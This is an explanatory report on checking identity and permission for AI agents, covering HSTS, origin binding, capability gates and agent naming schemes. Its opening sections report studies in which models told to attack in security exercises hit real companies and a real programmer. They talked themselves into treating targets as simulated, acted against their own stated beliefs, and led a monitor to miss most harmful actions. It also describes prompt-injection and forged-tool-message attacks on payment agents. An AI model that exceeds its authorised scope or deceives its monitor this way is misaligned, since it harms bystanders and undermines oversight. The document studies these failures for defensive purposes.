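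The model later recognised a real company and stopped, which Anthropic had treated as an encouraging sign in its July account. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate was zero when an invented company name replaced the real one, so the evidence had some effect, but not a reliable one. When the researchers inserted a statement that the target was real into the model's reasoning, it stopped every time.

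Pressure to finish the task seems to explain part of this. Given unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked those targets, but it always started looking for others that might be simulated. When the instructions let it end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every replay, within four turns of finding its target dead. An agent has less reason to convince itself that a wrong address is right if "I couldn't confirm the supplier's address" is an acceptable result.

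### Identity and permission

Claude Opus 4.7 usually identified the namesake company correctly from the evidence but still attacked it. When questioned during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was a real operating business and 75% of the time that its own access to the system was authorised. Its usual explanation was that the organisers had probably arranged this with a real company.

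Anthropic edited this transcript in three ways and counted how often the model then acted against the company.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
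| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record is evidence of identity, and it made almost no difference because the model already accepted what it showed. The banner and the note are evidence about permission, which the model had gotten wrong. The percentages are consistent with as few as 48 replays per condition, so chance could explain the difference between 69% and 67%, but not the drop to 23%.

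An agent's permission depends on the action and usually also on who the other party is. The bookkeeper's agent may download the form from the genuine supplier, but a certificate confirming the supplier's identity doesn't give the agent permission to delete a customer record. An instruction to pay the supplier doesn't cover paying a company with a similar name, so the agent needs to check identity to find out whether its permission applies.

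When an agent learns whom it is acting on, it should therefore often ask whether it has permission. Once Opus 4.7 had noticed that the company was real, it should have asked whether the company had agreed to take part. It raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

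The banner and the note also come from different sources. A website's owner can reasonably refuse an agent access, and the agent should normally respect that. But the owner can't expand what the principal has allowed, so the agent should ignore a banner that invites it to do more. The absence of a banner isn't permission, since hardly any company posts a notice telling AI agents not to delete user accounts.

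The 0% for the operator's note may not last over a long task, where a prohibition at the top of the prompt could be hundreds of turns old when it matters. In Mythos 5's transcript, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model transcripts.

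### Asked and acting

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap after Mythos 5 attacked a real programmer during one of AISI's tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from, adding up to 16 statements that the programmer was a real person or that the internet was real. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

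Six of the seven models tested, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was whether the programmer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The shopping agents in *ScamWorld* showed a milder form of this gap. A developer who tests an agent by asking it questions will overestimate how safely it acts.

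Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument the models made about whether the programmer was real, and every one they observed favoured the view that the programmer was simulated. One argument was that the code repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers now have such a file.

Mythos 5 could reason well about certificates. In one of the institute's simulated exercises, it saw what looked like a genuine GitHub certificate and argued that this must be the real GitHub, because a test environment couldn't have the matching private key. In another, it dismissed the certificate and everything else as simulated. The second answer was correct, because another AI model was writing all the tool outputs, including the results of the certificate checks.

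A model usually sees a line of text reporting that a check passed, and anything that controls the text can write that line. In one run, Opus 5 raised the possibility that the "ok" from its certificate tool was itself invented. The cryptography protects the software that performs the check, but the model has to rely on that software and whatever carries its output.

Giving the decision to a second model doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor, a model that looks for dangerous behaviour. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reviewer of an agent's payment should probably see the certificate result and the payee before the agent's explanation.

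### How far the results carry

The evidence about agents comes from a small number of unusual cases. Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven runs, all in exercises from one partner. The institute's incident adds nine runs out of 43, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name, so the mistake isn't unique to Claude. But all these models had been told to attack something, and ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The bookkeeper's agent hasn't been told to break into anything, though it may be under similar pressure to finish its task.

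The replays have weaknesses too. Most start from a transcript in which the model has already gone wrong, and a model may continue a bad course of action that it wouldn't have started. Other models simulated many of the tool outputs and graded the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, which makes the Opus 4.7 experiment more reliable than, say, the exact figure of 1% for Mythos 5.

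Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation of the incidents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. This is separate from METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked solely from that report, so their review neither confirms nor contradicts the experiments.

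Newer models do better. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. On the institute's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and its automated tester tried to provoke them.

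Training probably explains some of the improvement. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is a simulation" has usually been right. Anthropic also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible when it trained Mythos 5, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of these exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

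The newer Claude models are also better at noticing that somebody is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of the institute's runs, and its successors raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, but still attacked in about a third of those runs.

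## Building the check into the action

An AI model can say that a target is real and off limits and then attack it anyway, so giving the model better evidence is an unreliable safeguard. An enforced check instead prevents the action from completing unless the target matches, whatever the person or model taking the action believes. Browsers already have two such checks, one for certificate errors and one for logins.

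### A certificate error with no way past it

Hodges (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, specifies how a website can stop its visitors from clicking through certificate errors.

1. A browser connects to www.example.com over TLS without any error. Along with the page, the server sends an instruction to use only secure connections for a stated period, such as 90 days.
2. The browser saves the domain name and the period, and renews the entry each time it receives the instruction again.
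3. If a link or a user later requests an address on that site that begins with "http", the browser changes it to "https" before it sends anything.
4. If any TLS error occurs, the browser ends the connection and offers no button for proceeding.

Hodges calls the last rule "no user recourse". Under HSTS, users can't click through a certificate error and can only wait and try again, as they would if the server were down. In studies of ordinary certificate warnings, between a third and nearly all users clicked through, depending on the design.

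A browser receives a site's HSTS rule on its first visit, which an attacker can intercept, so HSTS has the same gap as trust on first use. Browser makers partly close this gap by shipping browsers with a list of sites whose owners have requested the rule. Unlike key pinning, HSTS accepts any valid certificate, so a site owner who makes a mistake can recover by installing a new one.

The third step addresses the worst result in Ahmed and colleagues' phishing tests, where agents sent credentials to the right domain without encryption. A browser with an HSTS entry for that domain would have switched to an encrypted connection before sending them. But HSTS works only in software that implements it, and an agent that can choose its own tools could choose one that doesn't apply it. The download tool curl, for example, applies HSTS only if the user supplies a file for storing the domain names.

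HSTS is no defence against phishing, as Hodges acknowledges, because a phisher's site can have a valid certificate for its own name.

### A login that works at only one site

Origin binding means designing a credential to work only with the site it was created for. A credential that the bookkeeper creates for an account at www.example.com, for example, won't work with any other site. Security keys, which are small devices that plug into a computer, use origin binding, as do passkeys, which are similar credentials stored on a phone or laptop. The current standard is *Web Authentication* (2026), from W3C, the consortium that sets many of the web's technical standards.

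1. To register, the site sends a random challenge and its domain name. The browser confirms that the name fits the page it has open.
2. The security key generates a new key pair, files it under that domain and gives the site the public key.
3. When the bookkeeper next signs in, the site sends a fresh challenge. The browser looks for a credential filed under the domain and adds the address of the page to the data for signing.
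4. The bookkeeper touches the security key to consent, and the device signs.
5. The site checks the signature with the saved public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

In simplified form, the signature covers

Hash(domain) ‖ Hash(challenge ‖ page address)

On a lookalike site, the browser looks for a credential under the lookalike's domain and finds none. If the phisher forwards a challenge from the real site, the browser still includes the phisher's address in the data to be signed, so the real site would reject any signature. The bookkeeper doesn't have to notice the misspelling. A six-digit code from a phone lacks this protection because it works for whoever types it into the real site first.

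The browser identifies a site by its name and certificate, so origin binding doesn't protect a name an attacker has captured. During September's registry hijacks, a browser would have treated the attackers' server as the real google.com.gh. The newest version of the standard also lets one passkey serve at least five related domains, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. This helps a company with a domain in each country, but an attacker who captures any of them may be able to use the login.

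### How well origin binding has worked

Google (2019) reported on a year-long study of account hijacking that it conducted with New York University and the University of California, San Diego. The study covered more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts and a sample of 1.2 million users, according to Security Boulevard (2019). Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks, while prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% and 90%. Among users who relied only on security keys, Google found none who fell for targeted phishing. Those users were probably few and unusually careful, so the keys may not fully explain the result.

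Google also required its own employees to use security keys from early 2017. The company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that, by July 2018, none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing. The requirement removes most of the self-selection, since careless employees had to use the keys too, but the result relies on Google's own account of what it detected.

An attack in the summer of 2022 is more informative because the phishers did deceive people. Twilio, a communications company, announced that a phishing attack had compromised it, and Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) describes a very similar attack on Cloudflare at about the same time. Cloudflare watches for new domains containing its name, but the phishers registered theirs so shortly before the attack that the monitoring missed it, as iTnews' *Twilio phishers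 went after Cloudflare, but failed* reports. Three employees entered their passwords on the fake site, which could also relay one-time codes within seconds. Cloudflare used security keys instead of codes, and the attackers could not log in.

Developers can give agents similar protection. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the model had the account details and could type them anywhere. A separate credential store could instead fill in each password only on the domain saved with it, so the model would never see the password and a lookalike site would not receive it. Security keys are harder to use with unattended agents because the standard requires a user's consent for each signature.

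### The confused deputy

Once an agent has logged in, it can use its permissions on the wrong thing. Hardy named this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run.

The compiler ran on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

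The compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and the operators, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names against a forbidden list would not have solved this, because the list would have needed an update for every new sensitive file. Hardy's company added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually had 14 "and"s and "or"s.

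Hardy's answer was the capability, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines as an unforgeable token that both designates a resource and gives the holder the right to use it. The customer passes the compiler a token for a particular file instead of a file name, and can't pass one for the billing file unless they hold it. The compiler uses the customer's token to write debugging output and its own token to write statistics, so it can't confuse the two.

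An agent that reads email while holding payment credentials is in the compiler's position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example similar to the bookkeeper's. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user permitted only reading. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the bank receives what looks like an ordinary request and pays.

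One remedy is to limit each action to what everyone in the chain may do:

permitted actions = user's grant ∩ first agent's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions

Here ∩ means the actions common to all three sets. The user granted only reading, so the result does not include payment, even though the finance agent could make payments on its own authority.

This is harder to maintain over a long task. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) points out that capabilities solve the problem for a single call, but a program that runs many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once. An agent with tokens for 50 suppliers can still use the wrong token, but it can only pay those 50, whereas an agent with a general payment credential could pay anyone.

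### Capabilities for agents, and how they performed

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gate between the model and its tools. For every action, the model submits a request stating its purpose. Software outside the model checks the request against written rules and, if the request complies, issues a signed token for that action. Under the example rule for sending money, a token is valid for one payment within 30 seconds.

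The gate also tracks where the payee's details came from. It rejects a payee that appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, but accepts the same payee if the user's instructions mention it too.

They tested the gate on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The last column gives the drop in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking.

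| Tasks and model | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | With the gate | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only tried to change what the model wrote, which a gate on tools can't prevent. Others used details that the rules didn't protect. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules before the test, but they had descriptions of the tasks. A company that can't predict its agents' tasks would probably block more legitimate work or leave more gaps.

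*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a much larger test of a simpler gate, which only enforces a list of payees and some limits. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI payment agent into breaking its rules, then replayed them against 14 models, with and without the gate. At the three levels where the rules allowed only listed payees, the models without the gate paid someone not on the list in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the gate, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, although 25,370 of them included a permitted payment.

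Uchibeke works for the company that makes the gate, and the bank was simulated. Zero failures was also the expected result, because ordinary software compared each payee with a list that the attackers couldn't edit. The result shows that this implementation had no obvious hole. The runs came from only 790 separate attack sessions, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/790, or 0.38% of sessions.

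Most of the models' own failures came from 103 attempts that included a forged message, which appeared to come from the tool for verifying payees and made it look as though the check had already passed. The forgery worked on seven of the 14 models but not on the gate, because the gate never read the conversation. But the contest had no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the gate would block a legitimate payment.

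The mechanism can be small. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a program of about 160 lines that blocked four kinds of attack, including a confused deputy attack. All four succeeded against a default agent setup.

Other proposals have no test results yet. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, from the company ChainIT, describe an authority record, which states who may act for an organisation, for what purpose and within what limits. An agent may pay known parties within its limits without asking. A new payee or a changed destination needs a person's approval, which covers a hash of the exact transaction:

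approval covers Hash(payer ‖ payee ‖ destination ‖ amount ‖ currency ‖ …)

If anyone changes the destination after the approval, the hash changes and the payment fails.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) focuses on delegation. In its example, a travel agent with a $5,000 budget gives a flight-booking agent a token for $1,500, and no agent can pass on more than it received. A wallet outside the models holds the keys. Quick cancellation requires either that services check a token's status online each time it is used, which adds delay, or that tokens expire within minutes.

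Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a mathematical proof that its action satisfies a formal policy. Gabbay notes that the proof doesn't show that the policy is right. For example, it could show that a payee is on the bookkeeper's list, but not that the right company is on it.

### Paying one invoice

These mechanisms can work together. Suppose the bookkeeper tells an agent to pay an invoice from the supplier, which takes card payments at www.example.com. The model reads the invoice and proposes a payment, but it has no card number and no direct internet connection. A payment gateway stores the card number, and all the agent's traffic goes through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf.

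1. **Find the payee.** The model gives the gateway a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The gateway looks up the domain in the bookkeeper's supplier records and ignores any link in the invoice. If the invoice shows a different domain, it asks the bookkeeper.
2. **Authenticate the connection.** The proxy connects to www.example.com and checks the certificate, the name and the log timestamps. If anything fails, it stops, and the model has no setting that would let it continue.
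3. **Compare the key.** The proxy compares the server's key with the one in a key store that the model can't edit. A match completes the check of the server, and the procedure moves to scope.
4. **Check the history.** If the key is new, the proxy looks at the age of the certificate, the date the name first appeared in the public logs, and the CA. It holds the payment if the certificate is less than two days old, and asks if the name is new or the CA has changed. Otherwise it saves the new key.
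5. **Check the scope.** The gateway confirms that the agent may pay this supplier, that the bookkeeper's records contain a matching order, and that the amount is within the limit.
6. **Act, ask or stop.** If everything matches, the gateway pays. If something is unfamiliar, it sends the details to the bookkeeper's phone, and the approval covers only that exact payment. If something breaks a rule, it stops and records the reason.

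The two-day hold in the fourth step is a compromise, because honest sites change their keys too. If a supplier renews its certificate every 30 days, about 2 in 30 payments (7%) will wait up to two days. Few invoices are that urgent. With seven-day certificates renewed every four days, half of all payments would wait, and the bookkeeper would need a shorter hold or advance notice of new keys.

If the supplier wants a bank transfer instead, the first step uses the supplier's account number from the records in place of the domain. The proxy then checks the bank's server, and pinning that server's key is practical.

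### Five cases

The bookkeeper's supplier is called Acme, and so is an unrelated business. The model can't direct a payment by name, because the gateway accepts only a supplier number. If the other Acme sends an invoice, its domain won't match the record. The remaining danger is that somebody saved the wrong Acme in the first place. Similarly, a proxy that allowed connections only to the exercise's own machines would have blocked Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a namesake, whatever the model believed about its permission.

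**An invented package name.** The invoice comes in an unusual file format, and the model suggests a Python package for reading it. The model made up the name, but an attacker has since registered it. The connection checks all pass because the agent is connected to the real PyPI. The first step works if the records list approved packages with hashes of the reviewed versions, since this package isn't on the list. A rule against recently published packages would also help. To prevent what Claude Mythos 5 did, the scope should allow installing packages but not publishing them.

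A fake invoice links to a lookalike domain, a misspelling of example.com. The gateway takes the domain from the records instead of following the link, and it reports the mismatch to the bookkeeper. Even if somebody had disabled the records lookup, the missing key and the new name would still be reasons for suspicion.

**A hijacked country-code domain.** Suppose the supplier is now in Ghana and uses www.example.com.gh, and attackers have taken over the registry. The name is right and the certificate is valid and logged, so the first two steps pass. The key is unfamiliar, so the proxy checks the history. The CA may not look suspicious, because September's attackers mostly used Let's Encrypt, as many honest sites do. But the certificate would be only hours old, so the gateway would hold the payment. The delay gives the registry time to recover, and when the proxy tries again it may find the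 old key. If the hijack outlasts the hold and the CA hasn't changed, the payment goes through.

A supplier can be exactly who the bookkeeper thinks it is and still never send the goods. Every identity check correctly passes. The scope check stops an invoice that has no matching order or exceeds the limit, but nothing in the procedure stops one that looks normal. Uchibeke's contest had a similar gap. At one level, hostile conversations led to a payment request in 79% of runs without the gate, nearly always for the listed payee. The rules allowed documented payments to that payee, and the gate could not check whether the money was owed.

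The table treats each step separately, as if the others were missing, and assumes that the bookkeeper has dealt with the real supplier before.

| Case | Payee from records | Valid connection | Remembered key | History | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same company name | Stops it | No help | Asks | No help if the namesake is old | Stops it if the namesake isn't on the list |
| Unregistered package | Stops it | No help | No help | Asks, if it covers the package's age | Stops it if only listed packages are allowed |
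| Lookalike domain | Stops it | No help | Asks | Usually asks | Stops it |
| Hijacked country-code domain | No help | No help | Asks | Holds the payment for two days | Limits the loss |
| Genuine but dishonest supplier | No help | No help | No help | Asks only if the site is new | Limits the loss |

Requiring a valid connection stops none of the five, but the procedure still needs it. If the proxy skipped this check, anyone on the network could claim to be www.example.com, and the correct name from the records would lead to an impostor.

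### What enforcement costs

A new supplier has no record for the first step to use, so somebody must confirm its details by phone before the agent can pay. A company that adds 20 suppliers a year can easily make 20 calls. A person who sends an agent to find the cheapest watch may want it to buy from a shop they have never heard of, which a strict list would prevent. A card number that works once, for a fixed amount, is more practical for that purchase because it limits the loss, although it doesn't identify the shop.

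*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that organisations that will receive requests from agents set similar limits: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These limits work even when an agent has no evidence of who sent it. They would give the supplier some protection from a badly behaved agent, as the gateway protects the bookkeeper.

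A list of approved sites is even less suited to open-ended research, since an agent comparing 200 suppliers has to read sites that nobody has approved. A developer can let the agent read widely without access to passwords or confidential data, and require the full procedure before it changes anything. This separation is imperfect because a request to read a page can carry data out in the web address, and a hostile page can influence what the agent proposes later. The payment gateway should therefore treat everything from the research as untrusted, including a new supplier's account number.

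Lists also become outdated. When a supplier moves to a new domain, the old entry blocks a legitimate payment, which is annoying but visible. If the supplier lets its old domain lapse and a stranger buys it, the entry still matches the name. The stranger's new key and certificate would only delay the payment, unless the CA had changed too. Short-lived tokens don't help, because the gateway would issue a new token from the outdated entry. Each entry should have a date after which somebody must reconfirm it.

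The hardest burden to control is the number of questions the gateway asks the bookkeeper. Fifty suppliers make about 600 key changes a year, and if the gateway asked about each one, the bookkeeper would learn to approve them without reading. If it asks only when a supplier's CA changes, and each supplier switches once every five years, it asks about ten questions a year, or about 30 in a year when 20 new suppliers are added.

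Binding the approval to the exact payment ensures that the gateway pays what the bookkeeper approved, but it can't make the bookkeeper read the request. The software should therefore compose the request from the records, without the model's explanation, and show the saved and proposed details side by side. If the domain or account number has changed, the gateway could withhold the "approve" button until the bookkeeper enters a code that the supplier has read out by phone, using a number already in the records.

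## Naming and certificate schemes proposed for agents

Suppose the bookkeeper's supplier replaces its invoice page with an AI agent that sends invoices and answers questions about them. The bookkeeper's agent now deals with another agent, and no person is watching at either end. Since 2025, engineers have proposed many ways to give agents names and certificates for such exchanges. Most reuse domain names, certificate authorities, signatures and logs, but they differ in which party they protect.

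### Who proves what to whom

A website may check whose agent is visiting so it can admit a customer's agent and turn away a scraper. An agent may check which other agent is calling before it reveals an account balance. Both checks identify the caller. To avoid harming a stranger, an agent needs the opposite check, in which the target proves its identity before the agent acts on it.

A certificate for the caller can't verify whom the agent is acting on. If Claude Opus 4.7 had carried one when it attacked the real company that shared the fictional company's name, the victim could have found out whose agent was deleting its records, but the certificate would not have helped the model identify its target.

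Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove its identity to a website. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google have been developing it at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body. An agent's operator publishes a list of public keys on its own domain, and the agent signs each request with a matching private key. The signature covers the website's name and an expiry time, so a site that receives it can't reuse it at another site. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. A website can therefore tell that a visitor is OpenAI's software, but the agent still relies on ordinary TLS to identify the website. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling automated visitors, so it has a commercial interest in the scheme.

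Most of the work described below focuses on identifying the caller, or applies only when the target is itself a registered agent. Callers do need better identification. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which none of the roughly 2,000 servers offering tools through MCP required authentication.

### Registering an agent

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues submitted the most detailed proposal, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, to the IETF in April 2026. Courtney works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates and would benefit if every agent needed both.

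An ANS name consists of a version number and a domain name, such as ans://v1.5.0.invoices.example.com. To register this agent, the supplier goes through the following steps:

1. The supplier sends a registration authority the domain name, the version, at least one address where the agent can be reached, and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The registration authority uses ACME, the protocol that CAs use for websites, to test whether the supplier controls the domain.
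3. It obtains two certificates. A server certificate from a public CA covers invoices.example.com, and an identity certificate from a private CA covers the full name with the version. The supplier can also bring its own server certificate.
4. It signs a record of the registration and adds it to an append-only log. After this step nobody can withdraw the record, only add a later one that revokes it.
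5. It gives the supplier the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which the supplier publishes.

The second certificate must come from a private CA because industry rules bar public website certificates from containing names that begin with "ans://". Browsers and ordinary programming libraries won't accept it, so each client needs an additional root certificate. At first, the ANS software would install the root of a single registration authority. Later, a shared registry would supply the roots of all approved authorities.

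### From a name to an accepted connection

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has its own ANS name and wants to ask about an invoice.

1. Its software takes the name invoices.example.com from the bookkeeper's records.
2. It requests the DNS text records at \_ans.invoices.example.com, which list the agent's versions, the protocols it supports and the location of its description. The software keeps the entries for its own protocol and chooses the highest version, 1.5.0.
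3. It connects over TLS. The supplier's server presents its public certificate, and the software checks it as a browser would.
4. The server asks for a certificate in return. The bookkeeper's agent presents its identity certificate and proves that it holds the key, and the server checks the certificate against the private CA.
5. The software compares a hash of the server's certificate with the one in the domain's DANE record, if DNSSEC signatures protect that record.
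6. It follows another DNS record to the agent's log entry. There it checks the signatures and the inclusion proof, and confirms that the registration is still active and contains the same certificate hash.
7. If the results are good enough for the task, it accepts the connection and asks its question.

Courtney and colleagues group these checks into three tiers. A client reaches Bronze after the third step, Silver after the DANE check, and Gold after the log check. The tiers describe what a client has checked, so two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent.

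After the handshake, the supplier's server can identify its caller by full versioned name, but the caller can identify the server only by domain. The log check is supposed to identify the server's version, but versions 1.5.0 and 1.6.0 can be active at the same time and share one server certificate, so a matching hash doesn't show which one answered.

### What Gold doesn't cover

Courtney and colleagues introduce ANS with the example of a payment agent that must decide whether an invoicing agent belongs to a supplier or to an impostor with a similar domain. They correctly point out that an ordinary certificate won't settle this. The checks ANS requires won't settle it either, because an impostor with a lookalike domain can pass the ACME test, get both certificates and enter the log. A client that starts from the impostor's name can therefore reach Gold with the impostor's agent.

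A registration can also include a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies an organisation in a worldwide register. An agent could compare this code with one from a contract. The LEI is optional, though, and because anyone can look up a company's LEI and copy it, applicants would need to prove that a code is theirs. The draft doesn't explain how they do this.

The higher tiers do make some other attacks harder. An attacker with a false certificate from a careless CA would fail the DANE check, for example. Two of the draft's rules weaken this protection:

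- If the log is unreachable, the client falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore remove the log check, as attackers could with OCSP. For a payment, the software should stop instead.
- If a different operator registers an agent at a domain that already has an active one, the registration authority must revoke the earlier registration. This is sensible when a domain has been sold. But the attackers who took over three countries' domains in September 2026 could have used the same rule to cancel the real owners' registrations, and an owner who recovered the domain would have had to register again.

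The design also appears to contain a mistake. The DANE record contains a hash of the whole server certificate, and this hash changes at every renewal even if the key stays the same. Yet according to the draft's list of operations, a renewal requires no change in DNS. If that includes renewals of the server certificate, the supplier's agent would fail the Silver check after the first such renewal.

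The same company may run both the registration authority and the log, in which case it could invent a registration and log it. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose, as their main remedy, publishing the log's root hash in an outside ledger. This would expose later changes to the log but wouldn't show that a new entry was true.

### How ANS has changed since 2025

The original design, in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), gave each agent a six-part name, such as a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa. The parts were the protocol, the agent, its capability, its provider, its version and any extra information. A client sent the name to a central registry, which looked up the agent and returned its address.

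| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Six parts, including a provider's name | A version and a domain name |
| Finding an agent | Query to the ANS registry | DNS, or independent search services |
| Certificates | One for each agent | One for the domain and one for the version |
| Record of registrations | Database | Append-only log |
| Translation between agent protocols | Inside the registry | In the developer's software |

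The switch to domain names is the biggest improvement for an agent that needs to find the right target. A domain name already has one holder, whereas "AcmeCorp" could refer to any company called Acme, and some new authority would have had to decide which of them could use it.

GoDaddy has also pledged to hand over its ANS implementation to the Linux Foundation, according to *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation*. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced on 23 June that it intended to launch the service. Working code is now available on the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, but the specifications are still labelled as drafts. According to the site, ANS establishes identity, while applications determine what another agent may do. GoDaddy, promoting its own product, calls ANS the "internet's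 first trust layer for AI agents" in a description quoted in TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*.

The Linux Foundation also hosts DNS-AID, a separate project that uses DNS to help agents find one another. Courtney and colleagues describe DNS-AID and ANS as complementary, with clients using DNS-AID to find where to connect and ANS to determine whether to trust the agent there.

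### Who was responsible last March?

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) addresses how an auditor can find out who was responsible for an agent that, for example, placed an order last March and has since been shut down. A website's certificate doesn't help with this, though it does help a client decide whether to connect now.

In DNSid, the organisation responsible for an agent uses one key to sign a DNS record, which names the organisation and gives the location of the agent's keys, current status and history. The agent uses a second key for its daily work. The first entry in the agent's history carries signatures from both keys, so an impostor can't attach its agent to the organisation's domain without the organisation's key, and the organisation can't claim somebody else's agent without that agent's key. If someone steals the agent's key, the organisation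 can still revoke the agent.

DNSid is stricter than ANS when evidence is missing. A client must confirm that the agent's status is active. If the status page doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate" and the client must not report the agent as verified. An application can still decide to go ahead, but it must keep that decision separate from the result of the check.

The history is the least finished part. Ihsanullah specifies what a log must record and prove, but not the format of its entries or proofs. For now, two companies must agree privately on a format before they can check each other's histories. Without the history, a client can't complete the check that links an agent to its organisation.

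Ihsanullah works at Identity Digital, which operates internet domain registries. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined the advisory council of the division behind DNSid. The draft recommends DNSSEC but doesn't require it, and says that DNSid's governance and privacy benefits are strongest if each agent has its own registered domain. To get the full benefit, a company with 1,000 agents would need 1,000 domains. There may be good reasons for this advice, but Identity Digital has a commercial interest in domain registrations.

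### One-hour certificates and names that are keys

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, proposes certificates that normally last one hour and describe an agent in much more detail. They state what the agent may do, how much it may spend, who delegated the task to it, which model it uses, and how trustworthy it is on a scale from 0 to 100. The trust score falls while the agent is inactive:

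current score = max(0, last score − points lost per hour × hours since the last update)

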